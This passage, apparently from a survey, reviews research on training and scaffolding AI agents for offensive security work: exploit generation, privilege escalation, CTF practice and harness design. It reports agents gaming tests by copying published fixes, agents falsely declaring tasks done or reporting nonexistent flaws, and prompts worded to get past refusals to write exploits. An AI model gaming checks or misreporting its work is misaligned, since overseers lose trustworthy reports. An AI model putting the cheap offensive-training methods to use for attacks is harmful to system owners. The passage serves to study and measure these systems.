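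The trained 32-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the two models that produced its training examples, which scored 30.3% and 24.5%. It could do so because it was trained only on their successful attempts. For 150 of the challenges, the researchers could also give those two models a contestant's write-up as a hint, which they removed from the record before training. In a test of six models, such hints raised the average number of solved challenges from 168 to 217.

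Some of what a model learns this way has little to do with security. The *Cyber-Zero* experiments included a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already specialised for software engineering. It solved none of the 323 tasks before training and 16.7% of them afterwards. A general model of the same size improved from 10.8% to 16.8%. Because the two models scored nearly the same after training, the specialised model probably scored zero at first because it couldn't work in an unfamiliar harness, a problem that a few thousand examples were enough to fix.

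### Adding rewards from a verifier

Imitation prepares a model only for situations its teachers got into, so if the model makes a mistake that no teacher made, the examples don't show how to recover. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards addresses this by training the model on its own attempts. A verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

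Reinforcement learning usually compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if all the attempts fail or all succeed. If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 16 attempts, that is 1.6% when p is 0.1%, 15% when p is 1% and 81% when p is 10%. It therefore helps to train the model by imitation first. If a round of imitation raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, about fifty times as many tasks become useful for reinforcement learning.

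In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) measured the two stages separately. Their task was privilege escalation, in which the agent starts with an ordinary account on a Linux machine and must gain administrator rights by finding a weakness in the machine's setup, such as a password left in a readable file. This differs from auditing source code, but success can be verified exactly because the agent must read a random secret that only an administrator can open. They started with Qwen3 4B, which runs on one consumer graphics card, and trained it first on 2,000 trajectories and then on its own attempts on automatically generated machines.

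The researchers tested each version ten times on each of 12 scenarios, with a limit of 20 rounds per run. The base model succeeded in 49 of the 120 runs (40.8%), the version trained by imitation in 95 (79.2%), and the final version in 112 (93.3%). A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, without this training, succeeded in only 51.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120 runs, but within five rounds it had succeeded in 66.7% of them, compared with 78.3% for the final version of the small model.

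Training the final model cost an estimated $121 in computing time, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a small change with a large effect. However, that figure covers only the version the researchers chose after training six variants at the first stage and four at the second. The larger model that supplied the trajectories also already succeeded in 99.2% of runs on the same test. Training transferred an existing ability to a model about one-twentieth the size, which is cheaper than producing an ability that no available model has.

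The size of the gain also depends on the instructions the untrained model received. In a follow-up test, it succeeded in 42.1% of runs with detailed instructions and 21.7% with minimal ones. The final model succeeded in 88.3% to 91.7% of runs, whichever version it received. The gain from training would have looked roughly 20 percentage points larger if measured with minimal instructions throughout. Better instructions could therefore have provided some of the improvement that came from training.

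Some successful examples teach a model more than others. Normann and colleagues compared training a student on trajectories from a teacher that had seen the solution with training it on the same number from a teacher that had only the information available to the student. With the teacher's full reasoning included, the student succeeded on 65.2% of unfamiliar practice machines after learning from the informed teacher and 73.2% after learning from the uninformed one. When the uninformed teacher's reasoning was removed, the student's success rate fell from 73.2% to 56.4%. An informed teacher goes straight to the answer, so the student never sees how to search for it or recover from a wrong guess. Hints produced more successful trajectories in CTF-Dojo, but each success obtained with a hint may teach less. Hints may still be worthwhile when successes are rare.

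More training can also make a model worse on machines it wasn't trained on. During reinforcement learning, success on unfamiliar practice machines peaked at 87% to 90% and then declined, while success on the training machines stayed high. The decline was steepest when the researchers gave extra reward for finishing in fewer rounds; one such version fell from 90% to 75%. Agents trained this way often tried familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work, an approach that succeeds only on machines like those in training.

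### Training a planner and leaving the agent alone

Reinforcement learning for vulnerability research takes a lot of compute because it needs thousands of attempts, and one attempt on a real code base can involve more than a million tokens. In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained only a planner, a separate model that writes a plan of at most 2,000 tokens on where to look, what sort of input to build and how to confirm the result. An existing agent with unchanged weights then carries out the plan. If the attempt fails, the system records what happened and the planner writes a new plan, for up to eight attempts.

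An earlier test suggested that the plan was worth improving. On CyberGym tasks with a description of the flaw, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini solved 23.5% without a plan and 24.0% with a plan from an untrained model. It solved 39.5% with a plan from a model that had seen the crash report and the repair. That plan helped more than giving the agent the solution material directly, which raised the rate to 32.0%.

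The researchers trained the planner on 260 CyberGym tasks and tested it on 200 others. The next table compares it with three alternatives that involve no security training, each allowed eight attempts per task.

| Agent doing the work | Independent attempts | Attempts with notes on earlier failures | Notes and an untrained planner | Notes and the trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
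| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |

The trained planner added 12 to 15 percentage points compared with the same planner before training. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the untrained planner did worse than no planner at all. The trained planner beat the strongest untrained alternative, agents that kept notes and revised their own approach, by 4 to 7.5 points. For GLM 5.1, that gain was 8 tasks out of 200, which could be chance.

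With GPT-5.4 mini, the researchers also tested the trained planner without notes. It solved 91 of the 200 tasks, compared with 85 for independent attempts, 106 for notes alone and 120 for the trained planner with notes. Keeping notes, a change to the harness, helped more than training here, although training added more when the agent also kept notes.

Training still cost little by the standards of model development. One pass through the 260 tasks required 4,160 attempts by the agent, or about $1,400 at Du and colleagues' estimated prices for GPT-5.4 mini. The planner was trained only with GPT-5.4 mini, but it also helped GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1. Someone can therefore use a trained planner to improve a commercial model's results without access to the model's weights.

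### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier's occasional mistakes do more harm in training than in filtering reports, because a person can still catch a bad report, whereas a model in training learns from the mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts every real success and 2% of failures. If the model succeeds on half its attempts, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are failures. If it succeeds on 1% of them, about 66% are. The same small error rate therefore distorts what the model learns more on harder tasks, where new ability would matter most.

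Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of open-weight models, argues that CyberGym's own check can give wrong verdicts because it compares the program before and after the repair. If the repair was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and the check rejects it. An unrelated change between the two versions can also reverse a verdict. The CyberGym team itself had found incomplete repairs, and Du and colleagues found that the benchmark's reference solution failed the check on three of their 200 tasks.

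For training, Xiaomi replaced this comparison with a test of whether the crash's type and function match those in the original crash report. The task description comes from the same report, so it specifies which crash the agent must cause. Xiaomi decided against using a language model as the judge because the model's verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

That instability is a reason for caution about one study of data quality. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on public exploits and vulnerability descriptions. Public exploit code is often incomplete or lacks the details needed to run it, so the researchers first filtered and tidied the examples. They report that the quality of the model's draft exploits improved by more than 42.5%, based on scores from a language model that read the drafts and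 rated them on eight criteria. Careful data may well have helped, but a draft can read better without working better, and only running the drafts would show whether they do.

Even an accurate check of the outcome can reward the wrong behaviour. In Xiaomi's programming tasks, some agents that were asked to fix a bug installed a newer release of the same software and copied the published fix. The tests passed, so training would have reinforced this behaviour. Xiaomi removed leftover solutions from the environments, restricted network access and used another agent to look for remaining shortcuts. In the final training run, confirmed cases stayed below 2% of trajectories.

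MiMo-V2.6 Pro scored 94.0% on CyberGym, up from 40.0% for the previous model, MiMo-V2.5 Pro. On Xiaomi's own security benchmark, the score rose from zero to 80.2%. Xiaomi had corrected CyberGym's test environments according to its own method, so the 94.0% is not comparable with the scores other developers report.

The increase also doesn't isolate the effect of security training, because Xiaomi had changed the earlier stages of training too. Security tasks made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning, which cost $2.6 million in total for the larger model. The other changes could matter much more, as they seem to have done in programming. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the old model scored 19.0%, while the new one scored 58.4% before reinforcement learning and 72.6% after it. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came before reinforcement learning began. If the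 security scores followed the same pattern, the security tasks would explain only a minor part of the increase.

### Why labelled code teaches so little

Many security teams use a simpler method, in which they collect functions from projects' histories, label each one vulnerable or safe, and fine-tune a model to predict the label. Examples are plentiful because every security fix supplies the code from before and after. However, the model never runs any code, and it can get the right answer for the wrong reason. If the vulnerable examples mostly decode files and the safe ones mostly print menus, the model can score well just by recognising file decoders.

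Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* by building two datasets from the same set of about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions. In one, the safe examples were unrelated functions, and in the other they were repaired versions of the vulnerable functions, which often differ by only a few lines. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on both. The results for Qwen3 8B, trained to answer without explaining itself, are typical.

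| Safe examples in training | Safe examples in the test | Vulnerable functions it flagged | Safe functions it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | Unrelated functions | 84% | 23% |
| Unrelated functions | Repaired versions | 97% | 94% |
| Repaired versions | Repaired versions | 72% | 62% |

In the first row, the model appears to detect vulnerabilities. In the second, it calls nearly every repaired function vulnerable, which suggests it learned what kind of code tends to contain flaws. Huang and colleagues call this the semantic trap.

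The failure is not visible in F1, the standard summary score, which combines precision and recall. F1 was 73% for the second row. The reported rates imply that about 57% of the functions in that test were vulnerable, so a program that answered "vulnerable" every time would also score 73%.

Training on the repaired versions did not solve the problem. In the third row, the model gave the right answer for 57.5% of functions, the same score the one-word program would get. The other four models scored between 55.6% and 58.3%.

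The 94% in the second row may be somewhat too high. Both datasets use the same vulnerable functions, yet the same model flagged 84% of them in one test and 97% in the other. One possible reason is that the researchers split each dataset into training and test portions separately. The model could then have seen some of the second test's vulnerable functions in training and flagged their repaired versions because they looked familiar. The third row avoids this problem because its training and test data come from a single split that keeps each vulnerable function with its repaired version.

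The researchers also fine-tuned the models on written explanations. Qwen3 8B then raised fewer false alarms on the repaired versions (43% instead of 62%), but it also flagged fewer of the vulnerable functions (49% instead of 72%). The gap between the two rates, which lets a user tell vulnerable code from safe code, shrank from 10 percentage points to 6. When the model was wrong, its explanations often misread the order in which the code runs or made up how library functions behave. A stronger model had written the training explanations after being told the correct label. Normann and colleagues' result with informed teachers suggests that this may be a poor way to teach reasoning, though nobody has tested the idea on labelled code.

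The training data partly explains why these detectors failed, but that doesn't make them any more useful. Huang and colleagues combined three public datasets and say only that more than half of the labels in each are accurate. A developer who repairs a flaw often tidies other functions in the same change, and an automatic procedure may label all of them vulnerable. A single function may also contain too little information to show whether it is vulnerable. For example, a missing length check can be harmless if another function has already made the check. No training method could extract a reliable rule from such examples, and a larger model with access to the whole program might do better.

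Even a detector with the rates in the first row would produce mostly false alarms in practice. In the earlier hypothetical program with 10,000 places to check and 20 flaws, it would report about 17 of the flaws and about 2,270 sound places, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct. A model trained by practice can avoid this problem because it has learned to run the program and check whether the suspected flaw is there.

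### How far the gains from practice carry

Normann and colleagues kept the names, passwords and files in their test out of the training machines, so the model could not succeed by remembering them. But ten of the 12 scenarios belonged to families of weakness the model had practised, and it succeeded in all 100 runs on those. An eleventh had no direct counterpart in training, but the base model could already solve it.

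The researchers had withheld the twelfth family from training. It involves Docker, a tool for running programs in isolated containers. The model succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs on this scenario, and those eight failures were its only ones in the whole test. In each failed run, it recognised the relevant weakness but could not use it to take control of the machine. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model with none of this training, succeeded in all ten runs. One scenario is weak evidence, but the result fits the view that practice improves a model's reliability much more on techniques it already partly knows than on those it barely knows.

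Xiaomi's results similarly differ between reproducing a vulnerability and exploiting it. Its security training consisted of reproducing known vulnerabilities, with examples from OSS-Fuzz, the service that also supplied CyberGym's tasks. On CyberGym, the smaller MiMo-V2.6 Flash scored 95.1%, about the same as the Pro version. ExploitGym requires a working exploit, which neither model had practised writing, and there Pro scored 17.8%, about three times Flash's 6.0%. Both improved on the previous Pro model's 0.2%, so some of the progress extended beyond reproduction, although general gains in programming may account for it.

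*Mastermind*'s planner transferred well between agents, including GLM 5.1, which ran in a different harness. How well it would transfer to unfamiliar software is less certain. Du and colleagues separated training tasks from test tasks but don't describe separating them by project. CyberGym has about eight tasks per project, so the planner was probably trained on some of the same projects it was tested on.

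The best evidence that capture-the-flag training transfers comes from Cybench, whose tasks are taken from professional competitions. Training on either set of trajectories raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 5.0% to 17.5%, or from 2 tasks solved to 7. But Cybench, like all the tests above, consists of problems with known solutions. Practising on solvable tasks doesn't teach a model when to give up on sound code, which makes up most of what an audit of current software examines.

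### Strong models without special training

Developers' own accounts suggest that the strongest models at security work are not necessarily those with the most targeted practice. In August 2025, OpenAI published a worst-case study of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. The company used reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag tasks to make the model as capable at attack as it could, but the model still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview for the skills that made it much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

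The gpt-oss and Qwen3 4B results conflict less than they seem to. Qwen3 4B started from 40.8% on tasks that larger models already handled almost perfectly, and it had capable teachers to imitate. A model that has already been through extensive reinforcement learning on programming has fewer recurring mistakes for further training to correct. The gpt-oss study shows that in 2025 a developer with ample resources could not use targeted training to make a mid-sized model outperform a stronger general one. It does not rule out better results from later methods or better training environments, and OpenAI had an interest in finding that its release was safe.

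Anthropic's statement is harder to interpret. "Not explicitly trained" rules out a programme aimed at these skills, but ordinary training in programming includes reading unfamiliar code, explaining crashes and testing repairs. In autumn 2025, Anthropic had also worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities for defenders. If it reused any of that training material for later models, Mythos Preview would have had some practice at these tasks, even though the material was not designed for it. Outsiders cannot check this, because developers do not publish their training data.

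A direct comparison between a general model and a security version from the same developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, could be more conclusive. But the security version might score higher simply because it refuses less. In early tests by Chen and colleagues, which used single requests worded to get past refusals, o3 declined to write an exploit about 40% of the time and GPT-5 more than 82% of the time. A model that refuses 82% of tasks can solve at most 18% of them, however skilled it is. Training that removed only the refusals could raise its score more than fivefold without teaching it anything about vulnerabilities.

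## How the harness changes what the same model can find

Retraining a model requires access to its weights or a developer that sells training as a service, but anyone who can send text to a model can write a new harness for it. Changing the harness can have almost no effect or produce several times as many successes. GPT-4.1's scores on CyberGym differed by only about 2 percentage points across Wang and colleagues' four harnesses. On the same benchmark, *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.9% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 86.8% in the paper's own harness.

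Changing the harness produces similar gaps in general programming. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Researchers often report differences of 2 to 4 percentage points as advances in models, so an undisclosed change of harness can easily hide a real advance or be mistaken for one.

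### The first gains from better tools

The best-known early result came from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. In *Project Naptime* (2024), Glazunov and Brand gave a language model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on its answers. They tested it on short programs from CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark whose original tests had simply asked models for an input that would crash the program. On the buffer-overflow programs, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum, which is the basis for Google's claim of an improvement of up to 20 times. On programs with more complicated memory errors, it rose about threefold, from 0.24 to 0.76. All these programs were small, so the model never had to search a large code base.

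Simple tools can also work well. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), the non-profit Palisade Research used ordinary prompts and common tools to solve 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks. The previous best, 72%, came from EnIGMA, a harness with an interface designed for security work. Palisade allowed several attempts per task, so the difference in scores cannot be attributed to the harness alone. The result still suggests that specialised tools mattered less than the basic ability to run commands and try again.

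### Choosing which code the model sees

A model can read only a small part of a large program at once, so the harness or the person running it has to choose which part. Irrelevant code makes the relevant lines harder to notice. In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan measured this with OpenAI's o3 and a known flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. o3 read the code in a single prompt and did not run anything. When Heelan supplied about 3,300 lines around the flaw, 8 of 100 runs found it. When he supplied about 12,000 lines, 1 of 100 did. With the larger input, o3 therefore read roughly 29 times as much code per success.

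Heelan chose the lines knowing where the flaw was, but a harness has to select code without that information. A narrow selection can also leave out other flaws. The larger selection contained a similar flaw that nobody had reported, and o3 found it in some of the runs that missed the known one.

Finding and understanding the right code also uses the most tokens. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) examined 200 runs on ten CyberGym tasks. The agents knew which function received the program's input but had no description of the flaw. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, ran in OpenCode, in EnIGMA and in CyAgent, the harness published with the Cybench benchmark. Locating and understanding code took 43% of all tokens, and reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it took 17%. In the 67 failed runs, however, that reasoning accounted for 40% of the obstacles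 that stopped the agents, and locating and understanding code accounted for 28%. A harness that found the right code faster might therefore do more to lower the cost of each run than to increase the number of flaws found.

Sometimes an agent needs information that is not in the code it can see. In *VAST*, Wan (2026) placed vulnerabilities in small web services behind an artificial workflow, a series of requests that an agent must make in the right order before it can reach the flaw. Three models each attempted 30 tasks at each of three levels of guidance. They succeeded in 12 of 90 attempts with only the service's own list of functions, 14 with a general hint about the kinds of precondition to look for, and 76 with a full guide to the workflow.

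More time would probably not have made up for the lack of a guide. On nine tasks with the same kind of workflow, Wan gave two models up to 500 turns and unlimited requests. Each solved one task, and every failed run ended before reaching the limit. But the person who wrote the guide had also designed the workflow, and the guide named the workflow's conventions and the order of its steps. Someone testing unfamiliar software has no such document. The 76 successes show how much specific knowledge helps once a harness has it, and the 14 suggest that general advice is a poor substitute. Playbooks like EvoHunt's fall between specific knowledge and general advice.

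### Letting the agent run the program

An input that should work according to the code often fails for a reason that appears only when the program runs. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing the result helps an agent. In each of its 60 tasks, drawn from 16 real C and C++ programs, the agent must produce an input that makes the program take a particular branch, which is one of the paths it can follow after checking a condition. A fuzzer had already reached every target branch, so each task has a solution. The agents attempted the tasks once with only the source code and once with a tool that reported roughly how close an input had come to the target branch.

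Seven models, all running in Claude Code, solved an average of 19.3% of the tasks without this feedback and 36.4% with it, a 1.89-fold increase. The share of runs that reached the function containing the branch rose 1.20-fold, from 62.6% to 75.2%. Among those runs, the share that also met the branch's condition rose 1.57-fold, from 30.8% to 48.4%. The overall increase is the product of these two. Feedback therefore helped more with working out the exact input than with reaching the code.

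Feedback also compensated for less reasoning. GLM-5.1 solved 4 of the 60 tasks at its low reasoning setting without feedback. Adding feedback raised that to 15, while switching to the high reasoning setting instead raised it to 11. Doing both raised it to 23. The difference between 15 and 11 could be chance, because each model had one attempt per task.

An input can take a chosen branch without breaking any security rule, so these tasks measure only part of vulnerability discovery. An agent looking for unknown flaws also has no target, so it can't measure how close it is. Shi and colleagues ran a third test that is closer to this situation. The agents saw which parts of a program their inputs had not yet reached, and they started from inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours. With 12 hours per program, five models found 13 distinct bugs in six of 11 programs. The researchers did not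 repeat this test without the coverage information, so it is unknown how much that information helped.

Being able to run a program helps an agent only if it does so. In 38 of the 200 runs that Lu and Chen examined, the agent never saw the result of any test input, and all 38 failed. EnIGMA and CyAgent accounted for 34 of these runs, which made up more than half of the two harnesses' combined failures. Some of these agents may have failed because they had no idea worth testing, not because they didn't test.

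### Keeping track over a long run

If a harness shortens a long record by dropping the oldest part, the agent may lose a fact it established earlier and have to read the same files again. Lu and Chen suggest this as one reason for the high costs of EnIGMA and CyAgent, which both shorten the record this way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on all ten tasks in OpenCode for $8.58 ($0.86 per success). It succeeded on five in CyAgent for $49.34 ($9.87 per success) and five in EnIGMA for $21.06 ($4.21 per success). The harnesses differ in other ways too, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from lost information.

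In the same study, Lu and Chen tested notes more directly by building a tool that keeps a structured record of how the program handles its input and when an operation becomes unsafe. The record separates what the tool has derived from the code from what the agent suspects. On 20 tasks, the tool reduced the total cost by 18.0% in Codex and 23.7% in OpenCode, and the success rate did not fall. It did not produce more findings, but notes on failed attempts did in the *Mastermind* experiments.

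A harness can also keep long outputs out of the record from the start. Furgale and colleagues' harness stores the output of each command as a variable in a live Python session and shows the model only a short preview. If the agent needs the rest, it writes code to search the variable. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 82.2% in this harness with about 1.1 million tokens per task, compared with 78.2% and 2.2 million tokens in PI, a deliberately minimal harness.

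### Dividing the work among agents

A single agent working on a large target tends to stop early or get lost in the details of one machine. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes ARTEMIS, a harness built to prevent both problems, and tests it on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. In such a test, agents look for weak passwords, outdated services and faulty configurations rather than flaws in source code, but the harness combines most of the functions described here.

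In ARTEMIS, a supervisor keeps a task list and starts sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. When a scan finds something promising, a sub-agent investigates it in the background while the supervisor continues with other work. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, with an average of 2.8. A separate triage module tries to reproduce each finding and removes duplicates before submission. ARTEMIS works in sessions so that it can keep going for many hours. At the end of each session, it summarises its progress, clears the model's record and resumes from the summary. A researcher watched every run and could stop it, and the university's IT staff helped to assess and repair what the agents found.

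The study ran GPT-5 in three harnesses and scored the valid findings by severity and technical difficulty.

| Harness with GPT-5 | Findings submitted | Share valid | Severity score | Difficulty score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS had six valid findings, and Codex and CyAgent had four each. About four-fifths of ARTEMIS's lead over Codex in total score came from the difficulty score and the rest from severity. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the comparison counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. ARTEMIS therefore helped partly by letting the model make good use of more computation. Each harness had only one run with GPT-5.

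On Cybench, where each task involves a single machine, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap of about one task. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. They had expected no real gain because ARTEMIS adds planning and persistence but no security knowledge. Dividing the work seems to help when a task is large enough.

ARTEMIS also introduced a fault, a tendency to submit a finding and move on. On one remote-control device, it reported a minor misconfiguration but missed a flaw that gave control of the machines behind the device, which most of the human testers found. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could carry out the attacks but had not recognised where to try them, and adding more sub-agents of the same kind would not necessarily correct that.

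### Rejecting false findings and unfinished work

Models report flaws that do not exist and declare tasks complete when they are not. A harness can require evidence before it accepts either claim. Furgale and colleagues placed a layer of ordinary program code between the model and the CyberGym benchmark. This code submits the agent's file, checks that the agent's explanation still matches the flaw in the task description, and resubmits each accepted file several times to exclude crashes that do not recur. The harness contains no other security knowledge. An agent searching for unknown flaws has no description to compare with, so only the repeated testing would apply directly to that search.

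The same group requires an agent on programming tasks to finish by filling in a form with the cause of the problem, the evidence and a command that verifies the fix. OpenCode instead ends the run whenever the model replies without using a tool. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 77% of GPT-5.5's failed runs in OpenCode ended within ten steps. Many of those runs might have continued if the harness had required proof. The researchers consider this a key difference between the harnesses, although they did not test the form separately.

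A check is less useful when it repeats the model's mistake. With GPT-5, only 55% of ARTEMIS's submissions were valid despite its triage module, about the same as Codex achieved without one. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server responded normally, but the response was the login page, shown again after the login failed. With a second version of ARTEMIS, which combined several other models, 82% of submissions were valid. Unlike a sanitizer, the same triage procedure can therefore let through very different shares of false findings depending on which models use it.

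### The same model in different harnesses

The largest gaps come from comparing whole harnesses, which differ in several functions at once. Within each row of the table, the model is the same.

| Model | Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | CyberGym with a description (Furgale and colleagues) | Codex, 64.9% | NVIDIA's harness, 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Ten CyberGym tasks without one (Lu and Chen) | CyAgent and EnIGMA, 50% | OpenCode, 100% |
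| GLM-5.2 | SWE-Test with feedback (Shi and colleagues) | Terminus 2, 10.0% | Claude Code, 41.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | SWE-Test with feedback (Shi and colleagues) | Terminus 2, 3.7% | Claude Code, 35.0% |
| GPT-5 | Cybench (Lin and colleagues) | CyAgent, 45.9% | ARTEMIS, 48.6% |

Much of the gap in the first row may have little to do with finding vulnerabilities. Codex scored 83.5% once it had instructions for submitting answers in the benchmark's format, which closed 18.6 points of the 21.9-point gap. But that run also had internet access, which NVIDIA's harness did not, and the agent might have looked up published details of the flaws. NVIDIA's lead over a properly instructed Codex with the same access could therefore be larger than the remaining 3.3 points, but nobody has measured it.

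Kimi-K2.6's 3.7% in Terminus 2, a general-purpose harness, also needs caution because it comes from one success, which implies that only about 27 of the 60 runs produced a score. In Kimi Code, the harness from the model's own developer, it solved 16.7%, less than half its rate in Anthropic's Claude Code. It scored lower in Terminus 2 than in Kimi Code even though it typically made more tool calls (242 compared with 68) and consulted the checking tool more often (25 times compared with 4). Access to the same feedback quadrupled its score in Claude Code but hardly changed it in Terminus 2.

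Companies that sell these systems also report large gains, but they rarely keep the model fixed. For example, the security company depthfirst claims a 90% gain from a comparison in which the base model also changed.

### Additions that made no difference or did harm

Lu and Chen added four existing methods, one at a time, to each of their four agents. The first compresses the record of the run. The second uses a cheaper process to rank suspected flaws in advance. The third reports which code each test input reached, and the fourth supplies a map of which functions call which. Each cell gives the number of successes on the same ten tasks and the total cost.

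| Agent | No addition | Compressed record | Ranked suspicions | Coverage reports | Map of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 8, $21.43 | 8, $15.94 | 10, $24.75 | 10, $17.00 | 7, $15.62 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10, $8.58 | 10, $11.26 | 10, $10.12 | 10, $10.97 | 10, $11.19 |
| CyAgent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5, $49.34 | 4, $28.10 | 2, $26.06 | 6, $15.25 | 4, $42.59 |
| EnIGMA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5, $21.06 | 4, $25.24 | 5, $21.00 | 3, $23.22 | 2, $58.22 |

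With one run per task, a difference of one or two successes means little. Of the 160 runs with an addition, 14 solved a task that the plain agent had failed, and 21 failed a task that it had solved. Both succeeded and the addition reduced the cost in only 39 runs. Coverage reports made Codex and CyAgent cheaper and slightly more successful, but EnIGMA did worse with them. OpenCode already solved every task without additions, and each addition raised its cost by 18% to 31%.

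The most common problem was that the information was not relevant to what the agent was trying to find out at the time. The ranked suspicions often concerned a different flaw or left out a condition needed to trigger it. The map of calls returned only fragments, so the agent had to read the source anyway. Coverage reports showed how far the agent's input had got, which was little help if the agent was wrong about the flaw.

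Coaching can fail in a similar way. Lee and Brumley repeated their V8 tests with automatic coaching messages during each run. These told an agent to submit something after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate when it had used three-quarters of its turns, and to continue if it stopped early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, or a similar building block for an exploit, on 22 of the 41 bugs, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved this on 8, down from 16, and the number of bugs it could trigger fell from 23 to 11. Coaching also roughly tripled the technical failures that cut Gemini's runs short, which may explain some of the loss. Claude Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 16 bugs, down from 18, while its average cost per run rose from $204 to $299.

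A harness tuned to one model may therefore make another perform worse. Even a comparison that runs every model in the same harness for fairness may favor one of them.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

A stronger model might plan its own search and check its own work before reporting, as a harness does for a weaker model. Shi and colleagues' results support this, because the seven models differed so much in ability without feedback.

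| Model in Claude Code | Without feedback | With feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 15.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% | 26.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 26.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 21.7 |

The best model gained the least from feedback, although it still had half the tasks left to solve. Feedback reduced its failures by 10%, compared with 29% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. Chance exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because a model that was unlucky in its only attempts without feedback will appear to gain more when feedback is added.

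Furgale and colleagues make a similar argument about reasoning effort. On SWE-bench Verified, their harness led OpenCode by 8.0 points with GPT-5.5's reasoning off and by 3.6 points at its highest setting. They conclude that the harness partly replaces the planning and checking a model does when it reasons more. Their results on Terminal-Bench are less consistent. At the highest setting, the lead over PI became a small deficit, which fits this conclusion. But the lead over OpenCode grew from 11.3 points to 20.2, so more reasoning apparently did not fix whatever OpenCode did badly on those tasks.

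On the hardest security tasks, the model has so far mattered more than the harness. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code using none of the bugs in a bare harness and one in Codex, while Mythos Preview did so using 18 in the bare harness. No harness in this experiment brought GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview's result, though how much the model and the system each contribute more generally is disputed.

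Codex did cut the average cost of a GPT-5.5 run, from $51 in the bare harness to $10. GPT-5.5 also gained engine-level building blocks on 20 bugs in Codex, compared with 13 in the bare harness. Some of the saving came from better management of the record, and some came from Codex stopping on its own. Technical details unrelated to skill can also lower the cost. When Lee and Brumley sent requests directly to the models' developers instead of through an intermediary, they no longer paid full price for text the model had already processed, which halved the cost per run without changing the results. A harness that adds little to what a strong model can do can therefore still affect how many attempts a given budget buys.

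## Agents that improve their own procedures on a small budget

People wrote most of the harnesses and instructions described so far, but an agent can also revise its own using records of its attempts. Security work suits this unusually well. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that many attacks have a built-in way to check whether they worked, such as whether a protected file opens or a decrypted message makes sense. Attackers can also earn enough from a successful attack to pay for a lot of computation.

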